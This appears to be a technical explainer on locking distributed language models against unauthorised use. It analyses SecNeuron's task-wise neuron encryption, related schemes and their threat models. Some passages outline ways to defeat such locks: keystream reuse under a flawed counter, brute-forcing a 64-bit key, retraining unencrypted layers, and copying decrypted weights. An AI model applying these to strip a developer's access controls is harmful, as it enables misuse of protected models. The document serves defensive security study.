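# Threat models for protecting deployed language models from unauthorised use

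## The parties, the attackers and the cryptographic terms

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. Many developers distribute their models as files, and anyone who has such a file can run the model on their own computers without involving the developer. Organisations with private data often prefer this to sending the data to an outside service, but the developer loses control of the model once the file is distributed.

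Research on protecting deployed models from unauthorised use aims to restore some of the developer's control over them. It usually does this with a lock, which is any change to the model that makes some or all of its abilities depend on a key or a permission. The developer is the party that trains the model, locks it and issues the keys. A deployer is a party that runs the model on machines it controls, and the developer has to treat the deployer as a possible attacker.

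*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock of this kind, SecNeuron, and gives commercial and protective reasons for wanting one. Training is expensive and may draw on private data, so a developer may wish to sell a model's abilities task by task. A model that can write software can also write malicious software, even for a customer who bought it for another purpose.

Suppose a developer trains one model that is good at medicine, programming and fiction, and ships the same file to three customers. A hospital pays for the medical task (Health), a software firm for programming (Code) and a publisher for fiction (Story). A fourth party has no agreement with the developer but has obtained a copy of the file.

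### Why ordinary safeguards fail on someone else's machine

The file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Many of the weights belong to neurons, small units arranged in layers. In the part of the model that SecNeuron locks, each neuron takes in a list of numbers x from earlier in the model and adds this amount to its layer's output:

c · σ(a·x + b)

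Here a is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a number called the bias, c is its list of output weights, and σ is a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron contributes nothing if c is all zeros, and noise if somebody has scrambled a, b and c. The ability to write code is spread over many neurons, some of which also matter for medicine or fiction.

A deployer has white-box access, meaning it can read and change the model's weights, while the customer of a hosted service can only send prompts. Most familiar safeguards rely on the model being hosted. An input or output filter is a separate program that screens what goes into or comes out of the model, so a deployer can choose not to run it. A deployer can also leave out a safety system prompt, which is text placed before the user's request.

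Refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model's weights. But it teaches the model to refuse certain requests and leaves the underlying ability in place. A cleverly worded prompt can still bring out that ability, and a deployer with white-box access can also train the model further until it stops refusing. Because the deployer runs the model on its own machine, it can try as often as it likes without being monitored or having an account banned.

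Wang and colleagues attribute a second problem to the wider meaning of abuse in this setting. Refusal training works from a list of things the model should never do. Writing a sorting program is not on that list, but it is unauthorised when the hospital does it and allowed when the software firm does. The developer could train a separate model for each customer, or remove the unwanted abilities from each copy by "unlearning", but would then have to make, store and send out a new version whenever a customer's permissions changed. Training a copy further on medicine need not remove its other abilities. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that the lock has to act on the ability itself and be reversible with a key.

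### Secrecy, denial and tracing

A developer might want to keep the weights secret, so that nobody can read or copy them. It might want to deny an ability, so that a given user cannot get useful results from the model on a given kind of task. Or it might want to trace misuse, so that when a copy turns up where it should not be, the developer can show whose it was. These aims are easy to confuse, and a scheme can achieve one without achieving the others.

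*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists protecting a model and authorising its use as separate design goals. Its scheme, KeyObf, disguises the model's parameters and structure and makes correct results depend on a user's key. The paper leaves tracing to watermarks, which are identifying marks hidden in a model's weights or behaviour. Watermarks can supply evidence after an infringement but cannot prevent one. Fingerprints, which are secret prompts and responses trained into one customer's copy, are also used for tracing.

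A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs code and holds data so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. If the hospital runs the whole model inside one, it gets secrecy without denial, because the weights stay hidden but the model still writes code for anybody who asks. Denial without secrecy is also possible, at least in principle, since a model could perform badly on Code unless the user supplied a password, even if every weight were readable.

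SecNeuron aims to achieve denial through secrecy. It encrypts the neurons that matter most for each task and gives the hospital keys only for those it needs for Health. A cryptographic proof can support the claim that the hospital cannot read the encrypted Code neurons, but only experiments can support the claim that a model without those neurons cannot write useful code. The US standards institute NIST (2025) draws much the same contrast for machine learning in general, noting that cryptographers can often prove security under stated conditions, whereas defences for AI models tend to be empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and vulnerable to the next new attack.

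### The attackers

A threat model specifies what a defence protects and against whom. NIST classifies attacks on machine learning by, among other things, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For locked models, it helps to arrange the same material in four parts: the asset, what the attacker holds, what the attacker may do, and what counts as success. The asset is mainly the model's ability at each task. Wang and colleagues add the training data as a second asset, because an attacker can sometimes get a model to reproduce personal details from it, or can work out whether a particular collection of documents was in it.

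| Attacker | In the example | Holds | May do | Succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive attacker | The fourth party | The locked file and no key | Read, edit, run and retrain the file | Any task works |
| Task-limited deployer | The hospital | The locked file and a Health key | The same, starting from a model with Health unlocked | Code or Story works |
| Coalition | The software firm and the publisher | Two keys and two partly unlocked copies | Pool all of it | Health works, or each gets the other's task |
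| Deployer who reads memory | The hospital, while the model runs | Unlocked weights in the machine's memory | Copy them out | It keeps a working model after its permission ends |
| Deployer who passes on a key | The publisher | A valid Story key | Give the key to the fourth party | Somebody with no agreement can use Story |

The last column can't be tested without a number. Wang and colleagues measure performance on a task as the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. For every task a deployer has no permission for, they require this share to stay below a threshold, δ. The developer sets δ for each task, lower for a sensitive one like Health and higher for Story. They also require that performance on permitted tasks fall by no more than a small amount, γ. Without this second condition, a developer could meet the first by releasing a model with random weights, which would perform badly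 on every task.

The threshold is above zero because almost any working language model will guess some tokens of a program correctly. This remaining accuracy is called the residual accuracy. Whether a given level of it is harmless depends on how useful it is, which the inequality does not settle. The condition also describes only the model as the deployer first unlocks it. A hospital with white-box access may then train that model on code, so a complete test would have to measure the model the hospital ends up with. Retraining a model to regain a blocked ability without the key is called a relearning attack.

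Wang and colleagues aim to stop coalitions from unlocking a task that no member has permission for, as when the software firm and the publisher pool their keys to unlock Health. Their threat model excludes coalitions that only share what their members can already unlock, as when the same two pool their keys so that both can use Code and Story. It also excludes a group that holds permissions for every task and rebuilds the whole model. They argue that a developer who wants to forbid such sharing should write that into the access policy or add something like a TEE. The exclusion is understandable, since someone lawfully unlocked each piece. But a publisher that writes software this way is using a task it never had permission for, which is the harm the developer set out to prevent.

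Discussions often omit the two attackers at the bottom of the table. A processor cannot compute with ordinarily encrypted weights, so the unlocked weights must exist somewhere on the deployer's machine while the model runs. Wang and colleagues treat theft of weights at this stage as a separate problem for hardware to solve. The hospital would gain mainly time by saving the unlocked weights, because the copy keeps working after the licence lapses. If the hospital buys Health one year and Code the next, it can keep both.

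Passing on a key takes even less skill. A lock that depends only on a key opens for anyone who enters that key, so once the publisher emails its key to the fourth party, the fourth party can do whatever the publisher can.

### "Passive" and "semi-honest"

The label "passive attacker" comes from Wang and colleagues, who use it for a deployer with no authorisation for any task. The label is misleading to readers who know the term from computer security. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a passive attack as one that tries to learn or use information from a system without affecting the system's resources, and an active attack as one that tries to alter those resources or affect how they operate. Research on language models also uses "passive" in this security sense. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), the passive adversary only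 watches encrypted network traffic between a user and a hosted model, while the active one controls part of what the user sends.

The fourth party in the example is not restrained in this way. It has the whole file and can rewrite any number in it. In Shirey's vocabulary it is an outsider, someone without authorisation, and its actions are close to an off-line attack, in which the attacker takes data away to analyse on a machine of its choice. The hospital that tries to unlock Code is an insider because it uses its authorised access in a way the authorising party did not approve. "Outsider" would be a better name for SecNeuron's passive attacker, but we need to keep the paper's term to check its claims against its own definitions.

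KeyObf divides the parties differently. Song and colleagues treat licensed users as semi-honest, a standard term in cryptography for parties who follow the agreed procedure but try to learn what they can from the information they receive. Such a user may analyse the model file out of curiosity or commercial rivalry. They treat outsiders as malicious. An outsider may have obtained the file illicitly, has no valid key, and may try anything, including disabling the software's credential check.

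Since cryptographers commonly use "passive" as another word for semi-honest, the two papers come close to swapping labels. By that convention KeyObf's passive party is the paying customer, and SecNeuron's is the thief. (To add to the muddle, Song and colleagues also call watermarking a passive defence, by which they mean that it comes into play only after the misuse.)

The more important difference is in what each paper assumes about customers. Song and colleagues add to the usual meaning of semi-honest the condition that licensed users do not intentionally share their keys or credentials. Under the textbook definition, semi-honest parties can pool what they have seen. The added condition rules out by assumption the last attacker in the table and much of the coalition. That may be reasonable for a hospital bound by contract and open to audit, but it is much less reasonable for a model that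 thousands of strangers download. Wang and colleagues more cautiously assume that the deployer is the adversary, though they do not apply this assumption fully, as the treatment of pooled permissions shows.

### The cryptographic terms

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. The standard method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Mouha and Dworkin (2023) explain in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* that AES encrypts only 128-bit blocks, using a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits, so longer data needs a "mode of operation", a method of applying AES repeatedly.

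Locks like SecNeuron use counter mode. The software counts upwards from a starting value and encrypts each count with AES. The results form a keystream, a run of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The software then combines the keystream with the data bit by bit using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same keystream again restores the data. Because each stretch of keystream depends only on the key and the count, a deployer can decrypt one neuron without decrypting the rest.

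Counter mode has two weaknesses that matter for anyone building a lock on it. No count may occur twice under the same key. If one stretch of keystream k covers two pieces of data, m₁ and m₂, an attacker can combine the two ciphertexts, and k cancels out:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The attacker then has a direct relation between the two secrets without learning the key. Mouha and Dworkin point out that counter mode also gives no protection against tampering, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The fourth party could therefore damage chosen weights and pass the file on, and the encryption alone would not reveal the change to a hospital that downloaded it.

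Symmetric encryption does not specify who should get which key. In ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption, the encrypting party attaches a rule to the data, and each user's key carries a set of attributes. A key decrypts the data only if its attributes satisfy the rule. For Health, the rule might be "Institution = Hospital AND Licence = True". *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, by Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, gave the first construction, which represents rules as trees. Each branching point requires some minimum number of the conditions below it, so an AND requires all of them and an OR requires one.

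The scheme has four basic operations. Setup produces a public key for encrypting and a master key that its owner keeps. Encryption takes the public key, the data and the rule. Key generation uses the master key to make a private key for a set of attributes, and decryption applies that private key to the encrypted data.

Bethencourt and colleagues consider resistance to collusion essential. A group pooling its keys should be able to decrypt something only if at least one member could have done so alone. For example, a hospital with a lapsed licence and a publisher with a current one together have both attributes that the Health rule requires, but neither has both, so their pooled keys must fail. To ensure this, key generation picks a fresh random number for each user and builds it into every part of that user's key, so that parts from different keys do not work together. The definition does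 not cover the publisher and the software firm sharing Story and Code, because one of them could decrypt each piece alone.

Security proofs for such schemes usually refer to a game called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker may first have any messages it chooses encrypted. It then submits two messages of equal length. A referee encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker must say which one it was from the encrypted result. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is its probability of being right minus ½. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can get more than a negligible advantage. In the attribute-based version, the attacker may also collect any number of private keys, provided that no single key satisfies the rule on the message the referee encrypts, so the definition covers users who pool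 their keys.

The game sets a demanding standard because the fourth party must be unable to tell which message the referee encrypted, even if it proposed the true weights of a Code neuron as one message and a string of zeros as the other. But this protection ends once someone holds a qualifying key. IND-CPA security does not restrict where the publisher sends the Story neurons after properly decrypting them.

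## How SecNeuron encrypts a model task by task

SecNeuron uses AES to encrypt neurons and attribute-based encryption to control who obtains the AES keys. The developer encrypts the model once and sends every customer the same file. The attributes in a customer's private key determine how much of the file it can decrypt, so a hospital and a publisher run different models.

### The three conditions

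Wang and colleagues write M for the original model and M^A for the model that a deployer with attributes A can unlock. P_t stands for accuracy on task t. The scheme should meet three conditions:

- on every task the deployer has permission for, P_t(M) − P_t(M^A) < γ_t
- on every other task, P_t(M^A) < δ_t
- for the training data D_t behind every other task, MIA(M^A, D_t) < ε and PII(M^A, D_t) < ε

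The first two conditions are the limits γ and δ written in symbols. The third protects the training data. MIA is an attacker's success rate at telling whether a collection of documents was in the training data (membership inference), and PII is the success rate at recovering personal details. Wang and colleagues score membership inference on a scale where pure guessing earns 0.5, so a small ε has to mean a small margin above guessing for MIA, which is not quite what it means for PII.

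SecNeuron defines each task by a dataset. Code is a collection of programs from GitHub, Health is a set of biomedical questions and answers, and Story is a collection of short stories. When the developer blocks Code, they block the model's ability to continue text like the GitHub sample. The inequalities don't determine whether this also blocks its ability to write, say, a spreadsheet formula.

### Choosing the neurons

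The developer begins by running samples from each dataset through the model and recording how strongly each neuron responds. For neuron n, the importance to task t is the mean absolute activation:

I(t, n) = (1/|D_t|) · Σ |z_n(d)|

Here z_n(d) = σ(a·x + b) is the neuron's activation on sample d, and the sum is over the samples. The measure comes from *Dissecting Language Models* by Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), who removed abilities from models by deleting neurons. They assumed that a neuron whose activation moves away from zero on code carries information about code, because most neurons have activations near zero on most inputs. They warned that the method only works for an ability that some dataset captures well.

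Some neurons respond strongly to everything, and deleting those would damage every task. SecNeuron therefore subtracts a penalty for importance elsewhere:

S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ · max I(t′, n), taking the maximum over all tasks t′ other than t

With λ set to 1, a neuron with importance 0.9 for Health, 0.2 for Code and 0.1 for Story has a Health score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Another neuron, with 0.8 for Health, 0.7 for Code and 0.1 for Story, has a Health score of only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The penalty makes the second neuron a much worse choice for a Health lock, despite its similar raw importance for Health, because removing it would also hurt the software firm.

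The value of λ also affects how much the tasks' sets overlap. With λ at 1, a neuron can score above zero only for the one task it matters most to. Lower λ to 0.5 and the second neuron scores 0.45 for Health and 0.3 for Code, so it may well enter both sets. (SecNeuron normalises the scores before using them. If that step shifts negative scores above zero, overlaps can occur at λ = 1 too.)

A threshold τ, between 0 and 1, determines how many neurons the developer selects for each task. The software sorts the neurons by their normalised score for the task and selects from the top while the running total stays below τ times the sum of all the scores. If a model had four neurons scoring 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for Code, and τ were 0.75, the software would select the first two, whose scores sum to 0.7. A larger τ encrypts more neurons, which lowers the accuracy a deployer gets without the key but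 increases the risk of damaging the tasks it paid for. Wang and colleagues suggest a larger τ for sensitive tasks, but they have no theory for choosing it and set it by trial.

This ranking may not find the best neurons to lock. The activation leaves out the output weights c, so a neuron that fires strongly but adds almost nothing to its layer's output can still rank high. SecNeuron also scores every neuron once, on the intact model, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots mostly deleted neurons in small steps and recomputed importance after each step, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for deleted ones. They found the stepwise version slightly better. Wang and colleagues say that a developer can substitute any better measure of importance, and the encryption does not depend on this one.

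### A key for each overlap

The sets of neurons for Health, Code and Story will usually overlap, so SecNeuron divides them into groups that share no neurons and gives each group its own AES key. One key per task would not work, because a shared neuron would need several keys at once.

| Group of neurons | Which permission opens it | Can the hospital open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | Health | Yes |
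| Code only | Code | No |
| Story only | Story | No |
| Health and Code | Either | Yes |
| Health and Story | Either | Yes |
| Code and Story | Either | No |
| All three | Any of the three | Yes |
| In no task's set (common) | Any of the three | Yes |

Each neuron is either in or out of each task's set, so k tasks give at most 2^k groups, including the common one. That is up to eight groups for three tasks, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. The real number may be lower because empty groups need no key. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) uses the same method to group the most important neurons in models that handle both images and text. Its four tasks give 15 groups rather than 16 because it sorts only the important neurons and so has no common group. Most of these neurons fall in the four groups that each belong to a single task.

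If each task's set of neurons is small, the common group is the largest. The developer encrypts this group too, because otherwise somebody with no permission could read most of the neurons straight from the file. Any customer with permission for at least one task can decrypt the common group. The hospital therefore runs nearly the whole model, missing only the neurons that the selector tied to Code or Story but not to Health.

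Each group's key carries a rule in two layers. The upper layer joins the tasks that share the group with OR, and the developer cannot change it. Below it, for each task, the developer writes a rule about customers, such as the hospital-and-licence rule for Health. The complete rule for the Health-and-Code group could then be:

(Institution = Hospital AND Licence = True) OR (Institution = Software firm AND Licence = True)

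With AND in the upper layer, the hospital would lose every neuron that Health shares with Code unless it bought both, and its medical answers would get worse. Wang and colleagues chose OR to keep the loss on permitted tasks small. But OR also lets the hospital decrypt some neurons that matter for code. Code is then protected only by the two groups that the hospital can't decrypt, "Code only" and "Code and Story".

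To make a key, the software draws a random element from the mathematical group on which the attribute-based scheme operates and derives an AES key from it. It then encrypts the random element under the neuron group's access rule. AES encrypts the billions of weights, so the slower attribute-based scheme only has to encrypt a few short secrets. The pseudocode calls for a 64-bit AES key, which the AES standard does not allow. This looks like a slip, because Wang and colleagues count 2^128 possible keys when they discuss security.

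### Which weights the encryption covers

SecNeuron encrypts each neuron's input weights a, bias b and output weights c under the key of the neuron's group. It uses counter mode and sets the counter to the neuron's index.

That choice of counter is dangerous if taken literally. Wang and colleagues run their timings on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters. Each of its layers works on lists of 4,096 numbers, according to *μ-MoE* (2025), so a neuron's input weights, at one byte each, fill 256 AES blocks. Neuron 10 would use counts 10 to 265 and neuron 11 would use counts 11 to 266. If the two share a key, nearly all of the keystream repeats, and anyone with the file can cancel it out. An implementation can avoid this by treating the index as a separate prefix, or nonce, and counting blocks from zero within each neuron. Wang and colleagues may have done that, since they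 describe counter mode in general as combining a unique nonce with a counter, but their pseudocode is ambiguous.

SecNeuron's formulas define encryption only for neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) layers. The encryption procedure has no step for two other trained parts of a language model: the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless refer throughout to encrypting the model.

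The size of SecNeuron's key list supports the narrower reading, in which SecNeuron skips the attention layers. This list, which SecNeuron can send to deployers, shows which key each neuron needs, and for OPT-6.7B it is about 513 KB. The model has 32 layers with 16,384 feed-forward neurons each, or 524,288 in all. At one byte per neuron, these take up 512 KB, which leaves no room for attention entries. The timings are harder to reconcile with this reading. Encrypting with SecNeuron took 136.65 seconds, and a baseline that Wang and colleagues describe as encrypting the entire model took 136.41 seconds. The baseline should have been much slower if it encrypted the attention layers and SecNeuron did not, so perhaps the baseline skipped them too.

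If SecNeuron encrypts only the feed-forward neurons, anyone with the model file could read roughly a third of the parameters, even without a key. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) gives 21.7 billion parameters for the attention layers of OPT-66B and 43.4 billion for its feed-forward layers. The dimensions of the smaller OPT-6.7B give the same one-to-two ratio.

There is some experimental support for choosing feed-forward neurons to deny a task. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons step by step to remove coding ability while preserving performance on general text, and recorded the largest gap between the fall in coding accuracy and the fall in general-text accuracy. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the gap reached 59.6 points when they deleted feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they deleted attention neurons. In Galactica, a Meta model that Wang and colleagues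 also test, the gaps were 52.4 and 41.7. But in EleutherAI's Pythia they were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference comes from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was used for OPT and Galactica but not Pythia. They left embeddings unchanged to avoid damaging particular words in every kind of text.

### Unlocking the file

The hospital asks the developer for a private key that matches its attributes. It tries this key on each encrypted group secret, and the key decrypts those whose rules the hospital's attributes satisfy. In the three-task example, the hospital obtains five AES keys, one for each "Yes" in the table. With five tasks, it could hold as many as 17 keys.

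The hospital's software then has to match keys to neurons. In what Wang and colleagues call transmission-efficient decryption, the developer doesn't send information about which key fits which neuron, so the software tries every key it holds on every neuron. In counter mode, decrypting with the wrong key produces different numbers rather than an error message, so the software needs a way to recognise real weights.

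For weights stored as floating-point numbers, the test of whether a neuron was decrypted correctly is the size of its largest input weight. A wrong key scrambles the exponent bits, which set each weight's order of magnitude. About half of all 16-bit patterns represent numbers of size 1 or more, so among thousands of scrambled weights some will almost certainly be enormous. Correctly decrypted OPT neurons had largest input weights between 0.01 and 0.17.

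That test fails for weights stored as 8-bit integers, because every pattern of eight bits is a legitimate value between −128 and 127. The software instead checks how the values are distributed. Trained weights cluster, so their histogram is much less flat than that of scrambled values, which spread evenly over the whole range. Wang and colleagues measure flatness by the variance of the histogram's bar heights. Both tests separated decrypted from undecrypted neurons without error in all six model families they tried. However, the tests detect noise, so they would not detect slight tampering with a genuine neuron's weights.

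Computation-efficient decryption adds the list of keys described above. The software looks up which key each neuron needs, decrypts the neuron if the hospital holds that key, and otherwise skips it.

In either mode, the software finally deletes the neurons it could not decrypt, a step Wang and colleagues call adaptive pruning. The hospital needs this step because scrambled neurons left in place would spoil its medical answers. Pruning also shrinks the model. When Wang and colleagues blocked one task, they could prune about 12% of the feed-forward neurons.

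### What it costs

Wang and colleagues measured these costs for OPT-6.7B with five tasks.

| Operation | First delivery | Each change of permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, using SecNeuron | 136.65 s; sends 6.4 GB plus 8.9 KB | 0.006 s; sends 694 bytes |
| Deployer, trying every key | 167.48 s | 167.48 s |
| Deployer, using the list of keys | 44.87 s; receives a further 513 KB | 44.87 s |
| Developer, re-encrypting the whole model | 136.41 s; sends 6.4 GB | 136.41 s; sends 6.4 GB |

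The last column shows the saving. If a hundred customers each change their permissions once, a developer who re-encrypts the model every time uses nearly four hours of computing time and sends 640 GB. With SecNeuron, the developer uses 0.6 seconds and sends about 69 KB, because each change requires only a new private key. Each customer still has to decrypt the file again, which takes between 45 seconds and three minutes, but that seems worthwhile to avoid downloading the model a second time.

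These figures apply to changes in who may use the existing tasks. To add a task, the developer would have to select and encrypt neurons again and send out a new file, because the score S compares each task with all the others, and a sixth task can change which neurons belong to the first five. Issuing a new key also can't revoke a permission, because the old key still decrypts the old file.

### Whether the tasks come apart

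All of this machinery is useful only if the groups closed to the hospital contain enough of the model's coding ability. Wang and colleagues call the requirement the Task Controllability Principle. Write S_t for the neurons the selector chose for task t. A set of tasks is controllable if every task t has some set S′_t within S_t such that:

1. S′_t has no neuron in common with the corresponding set of any other task, and
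2. deleting S′_t from the model brings accuracy on t below δ_t.

Read strictly, this definition is too weak for the scheme. Suppose that only two neurons, p and q, matter for Health and Code, and that the selector puts both in both sets. Deleting p ruins Health and deleting q ruins Code. The sets {p} and {q} don't overlap, so the principle holds. But both neurons belong to the Health-and-Code group, which the OR rule opens to the hospital, so the hospital can use the model to write code. To rule this out, S′_t must share no neurons with the full selected set of any other task. Wang and colleagues evidently intend this stronger version, since they describe the principle as a need for neurons "with no intersection with other tasks", and their argument about colluding customers relies on it.

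The definition also omits the first of the scheme's three conditions. It requires that deleting S′_Code should ruin Code, but not that Health should survive. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest group of neurons whose loss would wreck a model, and found that switching off as few as three was enough in a model of 72 billion parameters. In tests on models of about that size, performance collapsed on all seven benchmarks, from programming to general knowledge. A developer who locked those three neurons would deny the hospital Code, but would also deny it Health and every other task.

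From the principle Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the number of tasks, the Task Capacity Upper Bound. Let C_t be the smallest set of neurons whose removal brings task t below its threshold. Then a controllable set of tasks must satisfy:

Σ |C_t| ≤ |M|

where |M| is the number of neurons in the model. The proof is short. The sets S′_t do not overlap, so together they cannot contain more neurons than the model has, and no C_t is larger than the corresponding S′_t.

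Wang and colleagues state that the bound is necessary but not sufficient for tasks to be controllable, and in practice it excludes very little. Qin and colleagues, who count neurons more broadly than SecNeuron does, found three critical neurons in a model with more than 1.1 billion. If three neurons were enough to disable any task, the bound would allow over 360 million tasks in that model, even though the three that Qin and colleagues found cannot separate any task from another. Finding the true C_t is also impractical, so Wang and colleagues suggest deleting neurons in order of importance until accuracy falls below δ, which can overestimate the size of C_t. A developer therefore cannot establish whether its tasks are controllable by checking whether these estimates add up to more than |M|.

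The security of SecNeuron's encryption carries over from one model to the next, but the Task Controllability Principle may not. It depends on where training happened to put certain abilities, so it can hold for one model and list of tasks and fail for another. Wang and colleagues report that they could readily find suitable subsets, of about 15% of the neurons per task, in the large models they used, but anyone who applies SecNeuron to a different model has to check again.

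Other research suggests that the check is more likely to succeed when tasks are dissimilar. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on 46 tasks and six models, in which switching off the neurons most important for one task mainly hurt tasks of the same kind. The separation was sharpest for language tasks, where switching off these neurons cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. A developer would therefore probably find it easier to separate medicine from programming than to separate two closely related tasks. Pochinkov and Schoots likewise found it harder to remove Python from a model's programming ability than to remove programming from its general ability. Wang and colleagues accept this limit and advise treating Python and Java as a single task.

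Removing one task may damage another even when the two are distant. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding from OPT-6.7B, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only around 35%. SecNeuron's task may be easier because it has to preserve Health, which is narrower than general text, but the trade-off between δ and γ is the same.

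How easily tasks can be separated also depends on the model. Pochinkov and Schoots found tasks harder to separate in Pythia and smaller models than in the larger OPT and Galactica models. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), seven tasks shared at least 5% of their most influential neurons in two of Google's Gemma models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, one of the seven, a test of everyday physical reasoning, shared almost none with the others.

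Finally, the selected set depends on the sample used to choose it. *SelectInfer* (2026) ranks neurons by activity, much as SecNeuron does, and compares the most active 40% across small batches of prompts. Batches from different tasks overlapped by 24% to 26%, about what two random selections of that size would give if overlap means the shared part of the combined set. Batches of ten prompts from the same task overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5%, so a lock clearly has something specific to each task to act on. But two developers who sampled different programs from GitHub could lock noticeably different neurons for the Code task, and a hospital's requests might depend on neurons that neither developer chose.

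## Attackers who hold the model file but no key

The fourth party in the example has the same file as the hospital, the software firm and the publisher, but no key. If the developer has properly encrypted the whole model, this attacker is the easiest to stop. Several locks that need less computation leave most of the weights readable. The attacker is then much harder to stop, because they can repair the model instead of decrypting it.

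### Full encryption

Wang and colleagues tested SecNeuron on OPT-6.7B and on Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from Google. With every key, the two models predicted between 47% and 86% of tokens correctly, depending on the task. Without keys, both scored 0.00% on all five tasks. An image classifier with the same lock also scored zero on all four of its tasks.

These figures show what happens when somebody runs the software without a key, since Wang and colleagues did not try to break the encryption. An attacker could score above 0.00% by ignoring the input and always guessing the most common token. The argument that SecNeuron protects against the fourth party therefore depends on its cryptography.

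Wang and colleagues prove that SecNeuron is IND-CPA secure if its attribute-based encryption and its use of AES in counter mode both are. Their proof is a reduction, which turns an attack on the whole scheme into an attack on one of its parts. If an attacker could tell which of two equally large models the developer had encrypted, someone could use that attack to distinguish either two encrypted group secrets or two encrypted neurons, which contradicts the assumption that both parts are secure.

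The printed proof is only a few lines long, but cryptographers have a standard way to fill it in. Replace each encrypted group secret with an encryption of an unrelated random value. An attacker who noticed the change would have broken the attribute-based scheme. After the replacement, nothing else in the file depends on the AES keys except the encrypted neurons, so an attacker who can still tell the models apart has broken AES. With G groups of neurons, the attacker's advantage is at most

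G · (2ε_ABE + ε_AES)

where ε_ABE and ε_AES are the largest advantages that a comparable attacker could get against each part. Five tasks give at most 32 groups, so the multiplication barely weakens the guarantee. The argument also needs a condition that the theorem omits: the step that turns a random group element into an AES key has to produce a key that looks random.

If these conditions hold, the fourth party learns nothing useful about the encrypted weights except how many there are. Even if it suspects that the developer started from a particular public model, it could not confirm this by comparing the encrypted neurons with the public ones.

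### Where the guarantee could fail

The 64-bit key in SecNeuron's pseudocode is probably a misprint, but if a programmer followed it and padded the key with zeros, a well-funded attacker could break the encryption. A cluster testing a trillion keys per second would take about seven months to try all 2^64 keys, compared with about 10^19 years for 2^128. The attacker would recognise the right key because anyone can run SecNeuron's test for correctly decrypted neurons. Wang and colleagues' figure of 2^128 applies only to AES. An attacker could instead target the attribute-based encryption, whose strength depends on which mathematical group the developer uses.

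The ambiguity about counters is more worrying. If each neuron's counter starts at its index and rises by one per block, neighbouring neurons under the same key share nearly all of their keystream.

An attacker could then win the IND-CPA game almost every time by submitting one model whose weights are all zero and another whose weights are random. Counter value 11 produces the keystream for both the second block of neuron 10 and the first block of neuron 11, so the two ciphertext blocks are identical if the referee encrypted the zeros and almost certainly differ if it encrypted the random weights.

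The fourth party would still benefit from keystream reuse in a real model, whose weights are not all zeros. The same stretch of keystream could encrypt blocks from as many as 256 neurons. Since trained weights cluster around zero, the attacker could look for keystream values that decrypt all of those blocks to values that resemble trained weights.

This attack depends on reading the pseudocode literally, and Wang and colleagues' software may well avoid it. Song and colleagues are more careful, stating that KeyObf must not reuse a nonce under the same user key.

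A sound proof covers only what the developer encrypts. If SecNeuron encrypts just the feed-forward neurons, as its formulas suggest, the fourth party can read the attention layers and embeddings and try to train new feed-forward neurons to match. The theorem does not rule this out, since the attacker never decrypts anything. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the attacker could start from that model's neurons. Song and colleagues mention earlier research that found a similar weakness in schemes that run only part of a network inside a TEE. Wang and colleagues tested neither attack on SecNeuron, so the best evidence on how well such repairs work comes from locks that deliberately leave most of a model readable.

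### Withholding the most important weights

A small key is convenient because it fits into a TEE, which often has only about 10 MB of secure memory. In *CoreLocker*, Bai, Wang and colleagues make such a key by removing a few important weights from a model. They work with image classifiers, whose filters play roughly the role that neurons play in a language model. They rank the filters by the sum of the absolute values of their weights, remove the highest-ranked ones, and keep the removed weights as the key, which an authorised user puts back into the model.

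Removing 0.05% of the weights from one classifier, ResNet-164, left it with 73.3% accuracy. Removing 0.5% lowered accuracy to 51.9%, and removing 1% lowered it to 24.4%. Bai and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this to sell weaker versions of a model at lower prices.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea in a method called AdaLoc. The team overlaps with the CoreLocker group but is not the Wang and colleagues behind SecNeuron. AdaLoc sets the top 5% of a model's neurons to zero and keeps their values as the key. A developer who later updates the model trains only those neurons, and can therefore send authorised users a new key without replacing the rest of the file. Removing the key cut the accuracy of two models to near guessing. An image model fell from 81.4% to 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, and BERT, a language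 model, fell from 87.2% to 25.3% at sorting news stories into four categories.

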